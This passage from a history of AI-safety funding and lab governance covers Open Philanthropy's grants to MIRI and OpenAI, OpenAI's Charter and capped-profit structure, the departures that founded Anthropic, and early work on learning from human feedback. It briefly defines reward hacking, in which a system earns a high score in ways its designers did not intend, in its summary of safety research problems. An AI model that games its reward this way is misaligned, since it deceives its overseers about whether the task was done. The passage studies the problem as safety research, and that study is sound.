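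Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper impressed its outside reviewer. Open Philanthropy summarised its advisers' view by comparing the whole output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for safety. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI.

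In its case for OpenAI, Open Philanthropy gave special weight to the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. That possibility partly explains both its doubts about MIRI and its enthusiasm for OpenAI. Someone who expected AGI to take 50 years, or to come from a method not yet invented, would have had more reason to fund theory and less reason to fund influence over a particular lab.

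Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but settled on $500,000 for one. It gave several reasons for not refusing altogether. MIRI had worked on AI safety when almost nobody else did, and few people were clearly qualified to judge its research. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest of the four advisers, was the most optimistic about the research. His optimism counts against the suspicion that advisers with ties to OpenAI simply favoured their own side.

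MIRI had predicted the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed. In its response, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable but said two of the papers had led directly to a more important result, logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very favourably. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought there was a real chance that MIRI's unusual research would prove extremely valuable. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes the award as by far its largest to date and quotes Open Philanthropy's aim of covering about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy awarded a further $2,652,500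 over two years in February 2019, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019).

OpenAI's grant was 60 times the size of MIRI's 2016 grant and eight times the size of MIRI's 2017 grant. The two organisations' different needs explain part of the gap. MIRI spent about $2 million a year, and Soares had told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. MIRI couldn't easily have used $10 million a year for research, so the OpenAI grant was not simply money that MIRI would otherwise have received.

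But Open Philanthropy also judged MIRI and OpenAI by different standards. It commissioned anonymous reviews of MIRI's papers and published most of them. For OpenAI, it described office visits and conversations with its own advisers, OpenAI's leaders, safety groups and other labs, but no outside reviews of research. MIRI had to show that its work was good, whereas OpenAI qualified mainly because of its position in the field and its leaders' apparent values. This makes sense for a funder that wants access more than research, but as a result the public learned far more about MIRI's weaknesses than about OpenAI's.

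### Hoffman's objection and the replies

Some people thought that Open Philanthropy had got its seat cheaply, since $30 million was only 3 per cent of the billion dollars that OpenAI's donors had pledged. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, disagreed. He argued that if OpenAI gave up a seat for a sum too small to matter to it, it must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so anyone who looked at the totals would see a leading funder of AI safety treating OpenAI as the most important safety project in the world.

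Open Philanthropy agreed that its grants sent signals. It had settled on $500,000 for MIRI because that amount would "most accurately signal our attitude", and later explained that a larger grant might have implied too strong an endorsement. If $1.5 million a year risked overstating its support for MIRI, $10 million a year almost certainly signalled some support for OpenAI, and the written reservations could qualify that signal only for people who read them.

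A reader writing as Aceso Under Glass, a friend of someone closely linked to both organisations, objected that Hoffman had assumed a contest for status without showing that there was one. The reader questioned why OpenAI would need Open Philanthropy's approval when it had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted. OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for free because it valued his advice, and charged only to have an excuse for turning other organisations away. Or Open Philanthropy might have wanted to spend $30 million on AI and found nobody else who could use it.

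Hoffman replied that the last explanation contradicted the funder's own account, which put the partnership first. He accepted much of the first explanation, but wrote that if OpenAI had only wanted advice, it could have asked Karnofsky to come over and talk. A donation in return for a board seat looked more like a trade, in which Open Philanthropy publicly supported OpenAI and gained some influence over its direction.

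A reader he addressed as Alyssa had never heard anyone say that Open Philanthropy's involvement proved OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman worried that the endorsement would mislead people who took up the subject a year later, more than those who already followed it. He expected a newcomer to see one funder supporting both OpenAI and MIRI, hear no clear criticism of OpenAI from MIRI, and conclude that everyone agreed.

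Another reader suspected that Open Philanthropy wanted to support AI safety while keeping its distance from MIRI, whose combative manner might drive good researchers away from the field. This was speculation about motives, but Open Philanthropy had written in 2016 that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. Aceso Under Glass thought some of the anger at the grant came from people who had worried about AI when it was unfashionable and now saw more respectable latecomers getting the money. That might be unfair to the people who had worried early, the reader added, but the latecomers could still be better at preventing a disaster.

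Hoffman's argument explains what OpenAI might have gained from the endorsement, but not how much the endorsement mattered. He didn't identify a researcher who joined or a donor who gave because of it, and OpenAI had been hiring successfully for more than a year before the announcement.

### Whether the money sped up OpenAI

One of Hoffman's readers pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars was a pledge and that it might have received little of the money, in which case $30 million could matter a great deal. Later evidence supports this. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Musk gave $38 million, and OpenAI has put the other donations at about $90 million. If those include Open Philanthropy's grant, it made up nearly a quarter of all donations. OpenAI's nonprofit listed $51 million in expenses for 2018, according to WTOP News'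 *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), so $10 million would have covered about a fifth of that year's costs.

These figures weaken Hoffman's argument that the price was too low to matter, but the grant is still open to criticism. He had written that if the sum was large, his earlier objection applied, because Open Philanthropy would be paying to expand an organisation that increased the risk.

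The best-informed public answer comes from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Open Philanthropy was helping to give away and whom Altman had once wanted in OpenAI's five-person governing group. In a later forum discussion, Moskovitz said he had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky about them. He remembered Altman making a friendly invitation to join in, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined, and not trying to sell a seat to escape a worse deal. OpenAI already existed, and Moskovitz was sure it would have started without the grant.

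Moskovitz thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised funds and created its for-profit company before 2019. He thought it was also possible that its first donors would have given more instead. He hoped Open Philanthropy's participation had slowed the acceleration of AI, and was "quite skeptical" that it had added to that acceleration.

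Other participants weren't persuaded. One compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1 per cent chance each time of a result impressive enough to attract large investors. The numbers were only an illustration, but they show that the disagreement depends on how much OpenAI could spend without the grant. The chance of at least one success after *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so if OpenAI had $100 million, another $30 million would raise its chance from 63 to 73 per cent. If it could really draw on a billion dollars, the extra money would make almost no difference, because success would already be nearly certain.

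Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had seen investors pay for a good story and modest milestones long before any breakthrough. He also said OpenAI could in theory have asked its original donors for the rest of the billion. But they never gave most of it, and Musk, the largest of them, left the board in 2018. A group with OpenAI's reputation could probably have found investors to replace Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year, though perhaps on worse terms or later.

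Moskovitz had reason to judge his own grant kindly, and he was estimating what people would have done without it. His account makes it unlikely that OpenAI needed the grant to survive, but it doesn't rule out a modest speed-up. If he is right that the grant delayed the for-profit company, the money must have changed OpenAI's plans.

### Whether the seat changed OpenAI's conduct

When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it planned to assess later whether the partnership had resulted in "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Nobody has publicly named a difference that clearly resulted from Karnofsky's board seat.

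Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance concerns on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He wasn't sure how much more anyone could legally disclose. He also pointed out that it is hard to show what any single director achieves. When a director privately talks colleagues out of a bad idea, there is no visible decision to point to, and a director who supports a good idea may only be joining an existing majority.

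Karnofsky gave his own defence to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. The episode came out on 3 January 2023, according to Metacast's *Holden Karnofsky* (2023). But Karnofsky named Sam Bankman-Fried among the billionaires already interested in doing as much good as possible, which suggests that they recorded it before Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed in November 2022, and so probably before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous.

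He conceded that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad if nothing else changes. But he denied that OpenAI had been a net harm, saying it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He added that much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, so someone could regret OpenAI's existence and still think it better to have Karnofsky on the board.

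This distinction is sound, but if the grant is to be judged by Karnofsky's part in early decisions, a convincing defence would describe at least one decision that he changed. He gave Patel no example, perhaps because directors can't freely repeat what their colleagues say. Without one, the grant's supporters are asking outsiders to accept its main benefit on trust.

Karnofsky was on the board during some of OpenAI's most important changes, including the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019. Researchers who left to found the rival lab Anthropic had first gone to the board to try to push Altman out, but failed, according to *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a New York Times report quoted by Willison. Karnofsky was a director throughout this period, but it is unclear what part he played, and his marriage to an Anthropic founder would have made it awkward for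 him to take any. The episode suggests that a safety-minded minority on the board didn't give worried employees enough power to remove the chief executive, though it may still have influenced smaller matters.

Loeber's *A timeline of the OpenAI board* reports that Karnofsky resigned from the board in autumn 2021 (the exact date is unknown), citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had expected the informal relationships between the two organisations to help them communicate. Those relationships became a reason to leave once several of the people involved had left OpenAI to compete with it. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policies, according to Fortune (2025).

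On 8 September 2021, OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University, had joined the board. Karnofsky had invited her to take his place, according to Wikipedia's *Helen Toner*. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, and her research centre at Georgetown began with a $55 million grant from it. Karnofsky's influence therefore partly outlasted his time on the board, and Toner was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. But she had no obligation to follow Open Philanthropy's wishes, and the published terms of the grant did not guarantee it another director after her. We might expect a funder that valued the seat more than the money to have negotiated for such a guarantee.

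### Whether the grant silenced criticism

Some criticism continued. Hoffman published his essay within weeks of the announcement, and an audience member questioned Karnofsky about OpenAI's dangers at a recorded event three months after the announcement. Karnofsky answered at length and agreed that he had some concerns.

After 2017, MIRI received about half its budget from Open Philanthropy, whose executive director sat on OpenAI's board. This gave MIRI a financial reason to be careful about attacking OpenAI. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had also listed MIRI's undiplomatic communication with mainstream researchers among its reservations, and said it would like to address some of its concerns about MIRI's activities. An organisation hoping for a larger grant could easily have taken the complaint as a reason to soften its tone in general, not just with those researchers.

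But MIRI was already polite about OpenAI in December 2015, nine months before its own first large grant from Open Philanthropy and more than a year before OpenAI received its grant. Soares hoped to collaborate with the lab, and Yudkowsky later said that he had expected people to dismiss his views. These reasons would have kept MIRI fairly quiet without any grant. Open Philanthropy also said that it preferred not to provide more than half of an organisation's funding, partly to protect the recipient's independence, and it raised MIRI's funding without publicly asking it to support OpenAI. The grants may have kept MIRI quiet for longer, but nobody has produced a message or a witness to show this.

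Open Philanthropy's own silence is easier to explain. It had published a severe assessment of MIRI. MIRI's staff read that assessment before publication, just as OpenAI's staff read the page about their grant, so advance review alone can't explain the difference in tone. But once Karnofsky was a director, he had duties to OpenAI and access to its confidential business, and he could hardly publish a frank account of its failings while he hoped to correct them from within. Karnofsky, one of the best-informed people in AI safety, had given up much of his freedom to warn the public about a leading lab. Whether the board seat was worth that depends on what he achieved in private.

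In September 2026, Christiano, one of the two housemates named in the 2017 disclosure, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he tried to prevent the misunderstanding Hoffman had predicted. He wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He asked the rest of the world to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders could verify.

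## OpenAI's Charter, its for-profit arm and the departures that led to Anthropic, 2018–2021

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the principles it would follow, in April 2018, two months after Musk left its board. By the spring of 2021 it had created a for-profit company, accepted $1 billion from Microsoft and lost many of the researchers whose presence had reassured people worried about AI. Several of them founded Anthropic, another leading lab. These events led some of OpenAI's supporters to reconsider their support, though few did so in public.

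### The promise to stop competing

Brockman had raised some of the Charter's ideas with Musk that January in an email that OpenAI later released. He called "the moral high ground" the lab's biggest tool. He thought that, to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He also asked for a major expansion and predicted that OpenAI would solve safety, at least in broad outline, within three years.

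In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

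This promise was OpenAI's most direct answer to people who objected to a second leading lab. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that doesn't mind which team succeeds has no reason to cut precautions. A lab that could be relied on to keep the promise would behave like such a team near the end of a race, at least towards a competitor it trusted.

But OpenAI kept nearly every judgement for itself. It would decide whether a competitor shared its values and took enough care, whether that competitor was ahead, and whether its chance of success had passed 50 per cent. The Charter names no outside body to make these estimates or settle disagreements about them. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but someone would still have to forecast when a competitor would build it. The 50 per cent threshold is also only an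 example, since the Charter describes what a typical triggering condition "might be".

The promise also does not cover the most dangerous competitor, a careless lab. If one were about to finish first, OpenAI would be free to race it. If two labs each considered itself the more careful, both could make this promise in good faith and still compete until one of them finished.

Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It also expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. Sutskever had told Musk much the same in private two years earlier, and people who shared Scott Alexander's fear of openness now had a public statement of it.

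OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise as a safeguard in 2023. Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published that April, does not include it. He wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, though Altman's statement neither mentions the Charter nor withdraws it.

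### Capped profits and Microsoft's billion

OpenAI's leaders had concluded well before the Charter that donations wouldn't pay for AGI. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he put the hardware cost of AGI at up to $10 billion. In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people he had approached were interested in donating and had a "very large appetite" for investing. In December 2018 Musk, who had left OpenAI, told its leaders to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

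On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money and give employees a stake. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond that. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap after returning $1 billion. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020), drafted the previous spring by a machine-learning researcher outside the company, compared the limit to the returns from a very successful early investment. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman apparently said in 2021 that they were down to single-digit multiples, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

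The nonprofit's board, which included Karnofsky, would control the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI also repeated that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors received nothing.

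The cap did less than the board's powers to discourage a race. A company that has returned ten times its investors' money before reaching its cap has the same reason to rush for further returns as it would without one. OpenAI argued in 2023 that the cap removed the incentive to pursue unlimited profit by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. This holds for the largest gambles, because investors who would reach the cap with a safe system gain nothing from a riskier one. Below the cap, the limit determines who will own the wealth from AGI but has little effect on how carefully anyone builds it.

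Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that the obvious way to cover its computing costs was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had no obligation to license anything and wouldn't do so if it went against the mission.

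By the middle of 2020, OpenAI was selling access to its language models, its first commercial product. In March 2019 it had described its exclusive focus on research only as what it believed "today", so selling access didn't break a promise. But OpenAI changed its plan little more than a year later because of the cost of computing.

Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for an article in The Atlantic in September 2026, reported that the Microsoft deal also led to a dispute over the Charter between Dario Amodei and Altman. According to 龙's Chinese summary of the article, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI, because a merger was the likeliest way for OpenAI to keep its promise to assist a safer lab. Altman told him that Microsoft wouldn't agree. The summary lists this among the occasions when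 Amodei felt that Altman had misled him.

### Why Amodei and Christiano left

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful" of colleagues. OpenAI expected the project to focus less on products and more on research, and Altman looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with its founders. On LessWrong, readers of *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* worked out who else had left, listing Chris Olah, the policy director Jack Clark, and several researchers who had worked on GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had released that year. According to Mint's *'Why argue with someone you don't trust?'*, Amodei, his sister Daniela and nine others founded Anthropic.

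Amodei's explanation for leaving OpenAI has changed. When he left, he told his colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that he wanted to build a more trusted model. In a later interview reported by The Decoder, he said that he had led the GPT-3 project but that other leaders made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. He had come to doubt their sincerity, and thought that anyone who works for insincere people ends up contributing to "something bad".

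He was blunter in June 2026, in Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman*. There had been valid disagreements about safety, he said, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". He said he left because he thought OpenAI's leaders were dishonest and did not hold the values they claimed.

These accounts are compatible, since people can lose trust in their managers partly because of how those managers handle safety. But Amodei gave the harshest account when Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for customers. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by To Vima, reports that Anthropic's staff had a name for the strategy of presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors.

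Evidence from the time suggests that Amodei's distrust was partly about the risk of an arms race. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever considered raising money by selling rights to future AGI to governments, according to Roose's sources. That December Amodei wrote to them that the plan would worsen an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. The Wall Street Journal reports that he thought selling AGI to powers such as Russia and China was close to treason, and that he considered quitting. OpenAI's spokesperson told The Atlantic that OpenAI had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

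The Journal also describes quarrels that had little to do with safety. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project, complained that he didn't receive enough credit, and was angry that nobody had told him about a meeting with Barack Obama. In 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied. When Altman went to Amodei's house late that year to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

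In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to help people by selling them products, with "public-good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He put OpenAI in the first group and thought the ideal was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. The memo suggests that he had concerns beyond personal grievances, but it is unclear how much each contributed to his decision to leave, and his colleagues may have had other reasons.

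Christiano left early in 2021 for a different venture, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit devoted to theory. That spring he wrote in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, that his main reason was wanting to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He would probably have left earlier if Geoffrey Irving's move to DeepMind hadn't left him managing the alignment team. Years later he gave TIME a similar explanation, saying that theory was his natural strength and that he had spent four years on experimental work largely to get it started.

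He also said the timing was "definitely not a complete coincidence". Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had left, so he had less to gain by staying. But he denied that his departure was a judgment against safety work in labs. He was still fairly enthusiastic about OpenAI's alignment work, now led by Jan Leike, who had come from DeepMind, and recommended it to people who wanted to align the most advanced models.

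### Anthropic as a remedy or a repetition

Anthropic's founders could defend their decision with the beneficial-AI advocates' own argument. Safety researchers can influence a lab only if its managers listen, and the founders had concluded that they couldn't trust OpenAI's managers to do so. In their own lab, they could study advanced models under leaders they trusted. In the 2026 Bloomberg interview, Amodei described a wider hope that if most of the industry does the right thing, the untrustworthy companies will have little choice but to adopt the same standards.

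A critic of OpenAI's founding would have recognized this reasoning. In 2015 Altman and Musk had distrusted the leading lab, assumed that somebody would build AGI anyway, and decided that a more responsible competitor would help. Anthropic's founders drew the same conclusion about OpenAI. The objection to OpenAI's founding therefore applied to Anthropic's too, because in the race model a third team can raise the risk of disaster further, though by less than the second did.

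Several of Anthropic's founders had spent years on safety research, while OpenAI's founding team had no comparable record. DeepMind and OpenAI were also already competing when Anthropic was founded, so it couldn't have ended a period when one lab was far enough ahead to slow down. But Anthropic's founders had done a great deal to speed up that competition. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei pushed OpenAI to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors. People who thought larger models were dangerous had reason to worry about a new company run by the people who had been best at building them.

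The split also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's promise to assist a safer project. Anthropic seemed to fit the Charter's description about as well as any lab could, and OpenAI had just praised Amodei for sharing its goal of responsible AI. But the promise depends on one lab's leaders trusting another's, and Anthropic existed because that trust had broken down. In February 2026 Amodei admitted to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was struggling to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). By then both companies were heading towards a stock-market listing.

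### The public criticism and how people received it

In August 2020, a few months before the departures, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi asked on LessWrong whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Friends had been asking him this, usually after discussing GPT-3, and he couldn't find a recent debate about it. He noted that OpenAI did far more capabilities research than safety research and that its results would draw people into the field. He also credited OpenAI with having an excellent safety team and restricting access to its models, and he noted that its demonstrations might alert people to the danger.

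A former MIRI employee replied that the answer depends on what one compares OpenAI with. If it vanished, its staff might do the same research elsewhere, perhaps with less concern for safety. He said few people discussed the subject openly because those who knew most about OpenAI were closest to it and had to be careful, and because it is much easier to name three researchers who reduce the risk than three who increase it. He thought OpenAI had improved by becoming less open, and that people who took safety seriously should consider working there.

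Another reader thought OpenAI was probably doing net harm, because it was trying to reach AGI as fast as possible by a different route from DeepMind's. But the reader was impressed by the capped-profit structure and by OpenAI's caution over releases, which seemed to go against its short-term interests. In 2020, then, people who worried about OpenAI's effect on the world could still see its for-profit arm as a point in its favour.

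The most substantial disagreement was about scale. One participant argued that building large models early was relatively safe because it used up an overhang. If researchers first solved all the hard problems with small models, this participant said, the last step to superhuman AI would be sudden and easy. Shimi asked what would happen if OpenAI reached AGI while it was using up the overhang. Another participant thought that OpenAI had brought large models forward by a few years at most, since other companies could see that bigger models worked better. The reply was that OpenAI's conviction was scarce and mattered more than its money, because companies often ignore an obvious opportunity for years. For example, no researcher believed in neural networks for recognising images enough to try them until the necessary hardware cost about $1,000.

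When the departures became public, Shimi wrote that they made him think worse of OpenAI's effect on AI risk, and he asked the others whether they had changed their minds. One was more worried but knew too little to say anything definite.

While writing *What just happened?* in 2026, Richard Ngo reread the original question and found he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks this was because he was "scared of the alignment community alienating OpenAI", and says he is horrified by how sycophantic he had been. He joined OpenAI in 2021. His reconstruction is rare evidence that fear of offending a lab led someone to suppress criticism rather than just withhold his own, though it can't show why other people kept quiet.

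A blunter post appeared in 2021, after Anthropic's launch, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The writer quoted Yudkowsky's verdict on OpenAI's launch, pointed to the departures and asked why readers weren't "freaking out". The writer suggested that alarmed readers might stop funding OpenAI, stop endorsing its non-safety jobs, or persuade other labs not to hire people who stayed in those jobs. The writer wasn't recommending these steps, but wanted to know why nobody was taking them.

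The post also quoted Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Berger had mentioned the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI may have been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up the field. Berger said that well-meant warnings could have done harm in this way, and that he hadn't seen the community grapple with the possibility. His claim was weaker than Yudkowsky's, because he didn't say that Nielsen was right or that the effect was clearly bad.

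A researcher who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 replied that people with inside experience and a negative impression, including him, felt unable to speak freely. As an employee of a competitor, he also had a conflict of interest. Critics therefore had to argue mostly from public events, and OpenAI's supporters could easily answer that the critics lacked the full picture. Ngo blames Christiano in particular for not speaking out. He could find no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, and he argues that people then took Christiano's reputation for careful thought as evidence for OpenAI's whole strategy. Ngo concedes that people rarely criticise their employers in public, but thinks that the leader of a movement should.

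### Advice on whether to work at a lab

The forum post singled out 80,000 Hours because its job board listed openings at OpenAI, including some outside safety. Many people who wanted to reduce the risk from AI used the board to find work, so a listing could look like a recommendation. 80,000 Hours explained its reasoning most fully in later guidance, arguing that people at leading labs could do valuable safety research, learn scarce skills and influence the company's decisions, but warning that some jobs might do harm by speeding up AI. Influence is the hardest of these benefits to defend after a year in which several of OpenAI's most senior safety-minded staff had given up on influencing the company, because it alone depends on managers listening.

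Christiano gave a more quantitative argument in his 2021 session. Even if he tried full-time to advance AI, he wrote, he would be a small part of that effort, but he was a much larger part of the work that people would miss if AI came sooner. For example, if safety-minded researchers made up one in a thousand of the people advancing AI and half of those working on alignment, and they all withdrew, this would barely delay AI but would halve the alignment work.

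A reader pointed out the weakness in Christiano's argument. If people worried about AI are right about something important that most researchers have missed, they may advance capabilities as much as a far larger group would. Amodei's early belief in larger models is an example. In an unpublished 2017 paper, he argued that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale, and he then helped OpenAI act on this before most of the field believed it. Measured by headcount, his share of the progress that followed would be almost nothing. Christiano's argument works better for a typical safety researcher than for the few who decide what a lab will build.

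Christiano listed ways his career might turn out to have been bad for the world. He might have given "social cover for irresponsible projects", making it harder for the world to block them. His alignment techniques might also have hastened dangerous AI by making powerful systems more useful to their developers. MIRI-aligned critics made both complaints about labs. He thought that, for people making a serious effort to do good, the possibility of achieving nothing usually matters much more than the possibility of doing harm.

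### MIRI's turn to private research

In November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would keep new results inside MIRI unless they specifically decided to release them. He feared that some results might help people build AGI before anyone could align it. He also wanted researchers to be free to follow an idea without first worrying about whether it was safe to publish. A few years earlier, critics had objected to OpenAI giving away its discoveries, and MIRI was now applying the same standard to itself.

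As Ngo understands it, MIRI was also trying at one stage to build AGI itself, using its own theory, because it thought nobody could align systems made with existing methods. If so, both sides had found reasons to build the technology they feared. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that its newer research had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

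MIRI's privacy hampered the wider debate. Christiano wrote in 2021 that MIRI's researchers had views about why machine learning is likely to produce systems that pursue goals of their own, especially in unfamiliar situations, but had written these up badly or not at all. He didn't blame the disclosure policy, and said the views were hard to put into words. Still, these views were close to the centre of MIRI's disagreement with the labs, and a researcher choosing between MIRI and the labs had little to read on MIRI's side.

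In November 2021, the same month Soares corrected his old welcome to OpenAI, MIRI published a long discussion in which Yudkowsky argued that very few labs could keep a dangerous result secret. If he was right, a careful lab that discovered how to build AGI might have little time to make it safe before less careful competitors learned the method. Private intentions like those Sutskever had described to Musk would then offer little protection, since a lab would also need staff and owners who could keep a secret, and security strong enough to protect it.

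One LessWrong commenter who shared Yudkowsky's fears thought the labs' conduct mattered less. He had never thought slowing the race was worth considering, because he believed it was already out of control and nobody knew who all the competitors were. He suggested that people at DeepMind or MIRI might feel differently because they knew most of the leading researchers and had some chance of influencing them.

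## Learning from human feedback: from safety project to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people prefer. Christiano, Amodei and other researchers who worried about advanced AI made it practical in the late 2010s as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT in 2022. Beneficial-AI advocates can cite RLHF as safety research that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all took up, while critics can cite its history as evidence that safety teams help labs build products and attract investors.

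### Safety problems for machine-learning researchers

In June 2016 Amodei, Christiano, Chris Olah, John Schulman and two colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wanted to identify safety problems "ready for experimentation today", and they concentrated on accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes their definition of an accident, in which designers have a task in mind but the system they build for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". This definition covers household robots as well as superintelligence, so researchers could work on the problem without believing that AI might wipe people out.

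*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists the five problems they chose. One is avoiding negative side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. Another is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. Safe exploration means trying new actions without doing serious damage, and robustness to distributional change means coping with situations unlike those in training. Scalable oversight means supervising a system that does far more than people have time to check.

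Unlike MIRI's researchers, Amodei and his co-authors described safety in ordinary machine learning terms, so that people could study it on existing systems. Researchers at a lab could then work on safety without changing fields, but their work would depend on the systems the lab was building. Within a year, Amodei and Christiano were both at OpenAI and had results on scalable oversight, one of the five problems.

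### Learning a reward from comparisons

A reinforcement-learning agent needs a reward to aim for, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. It isn't clear, for example, how to calculate from a robot's sensor readings how well it has scrambled an egg. A person can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but can't watch and score the thousands of hours of practice that an agent may need. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by training a second neural network, a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Three of the researchers, including Legg, worked at DeepMind, so its rivalry with OpenAI had not ended cooperation on safety.

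Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent practises, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good or declines to compare them.
3. A second training process adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons that people have made so far.

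To turn a choice between clips into a reward, Christiano and colleagues used a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, added up over every step. The model then predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

P = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

If the first clip has a total of 3 and the second a total of 2, P is 0.73. Training penalises the model by −ln of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if the person chose the second, so choices to which the model gave a low probability change it most. P depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged.

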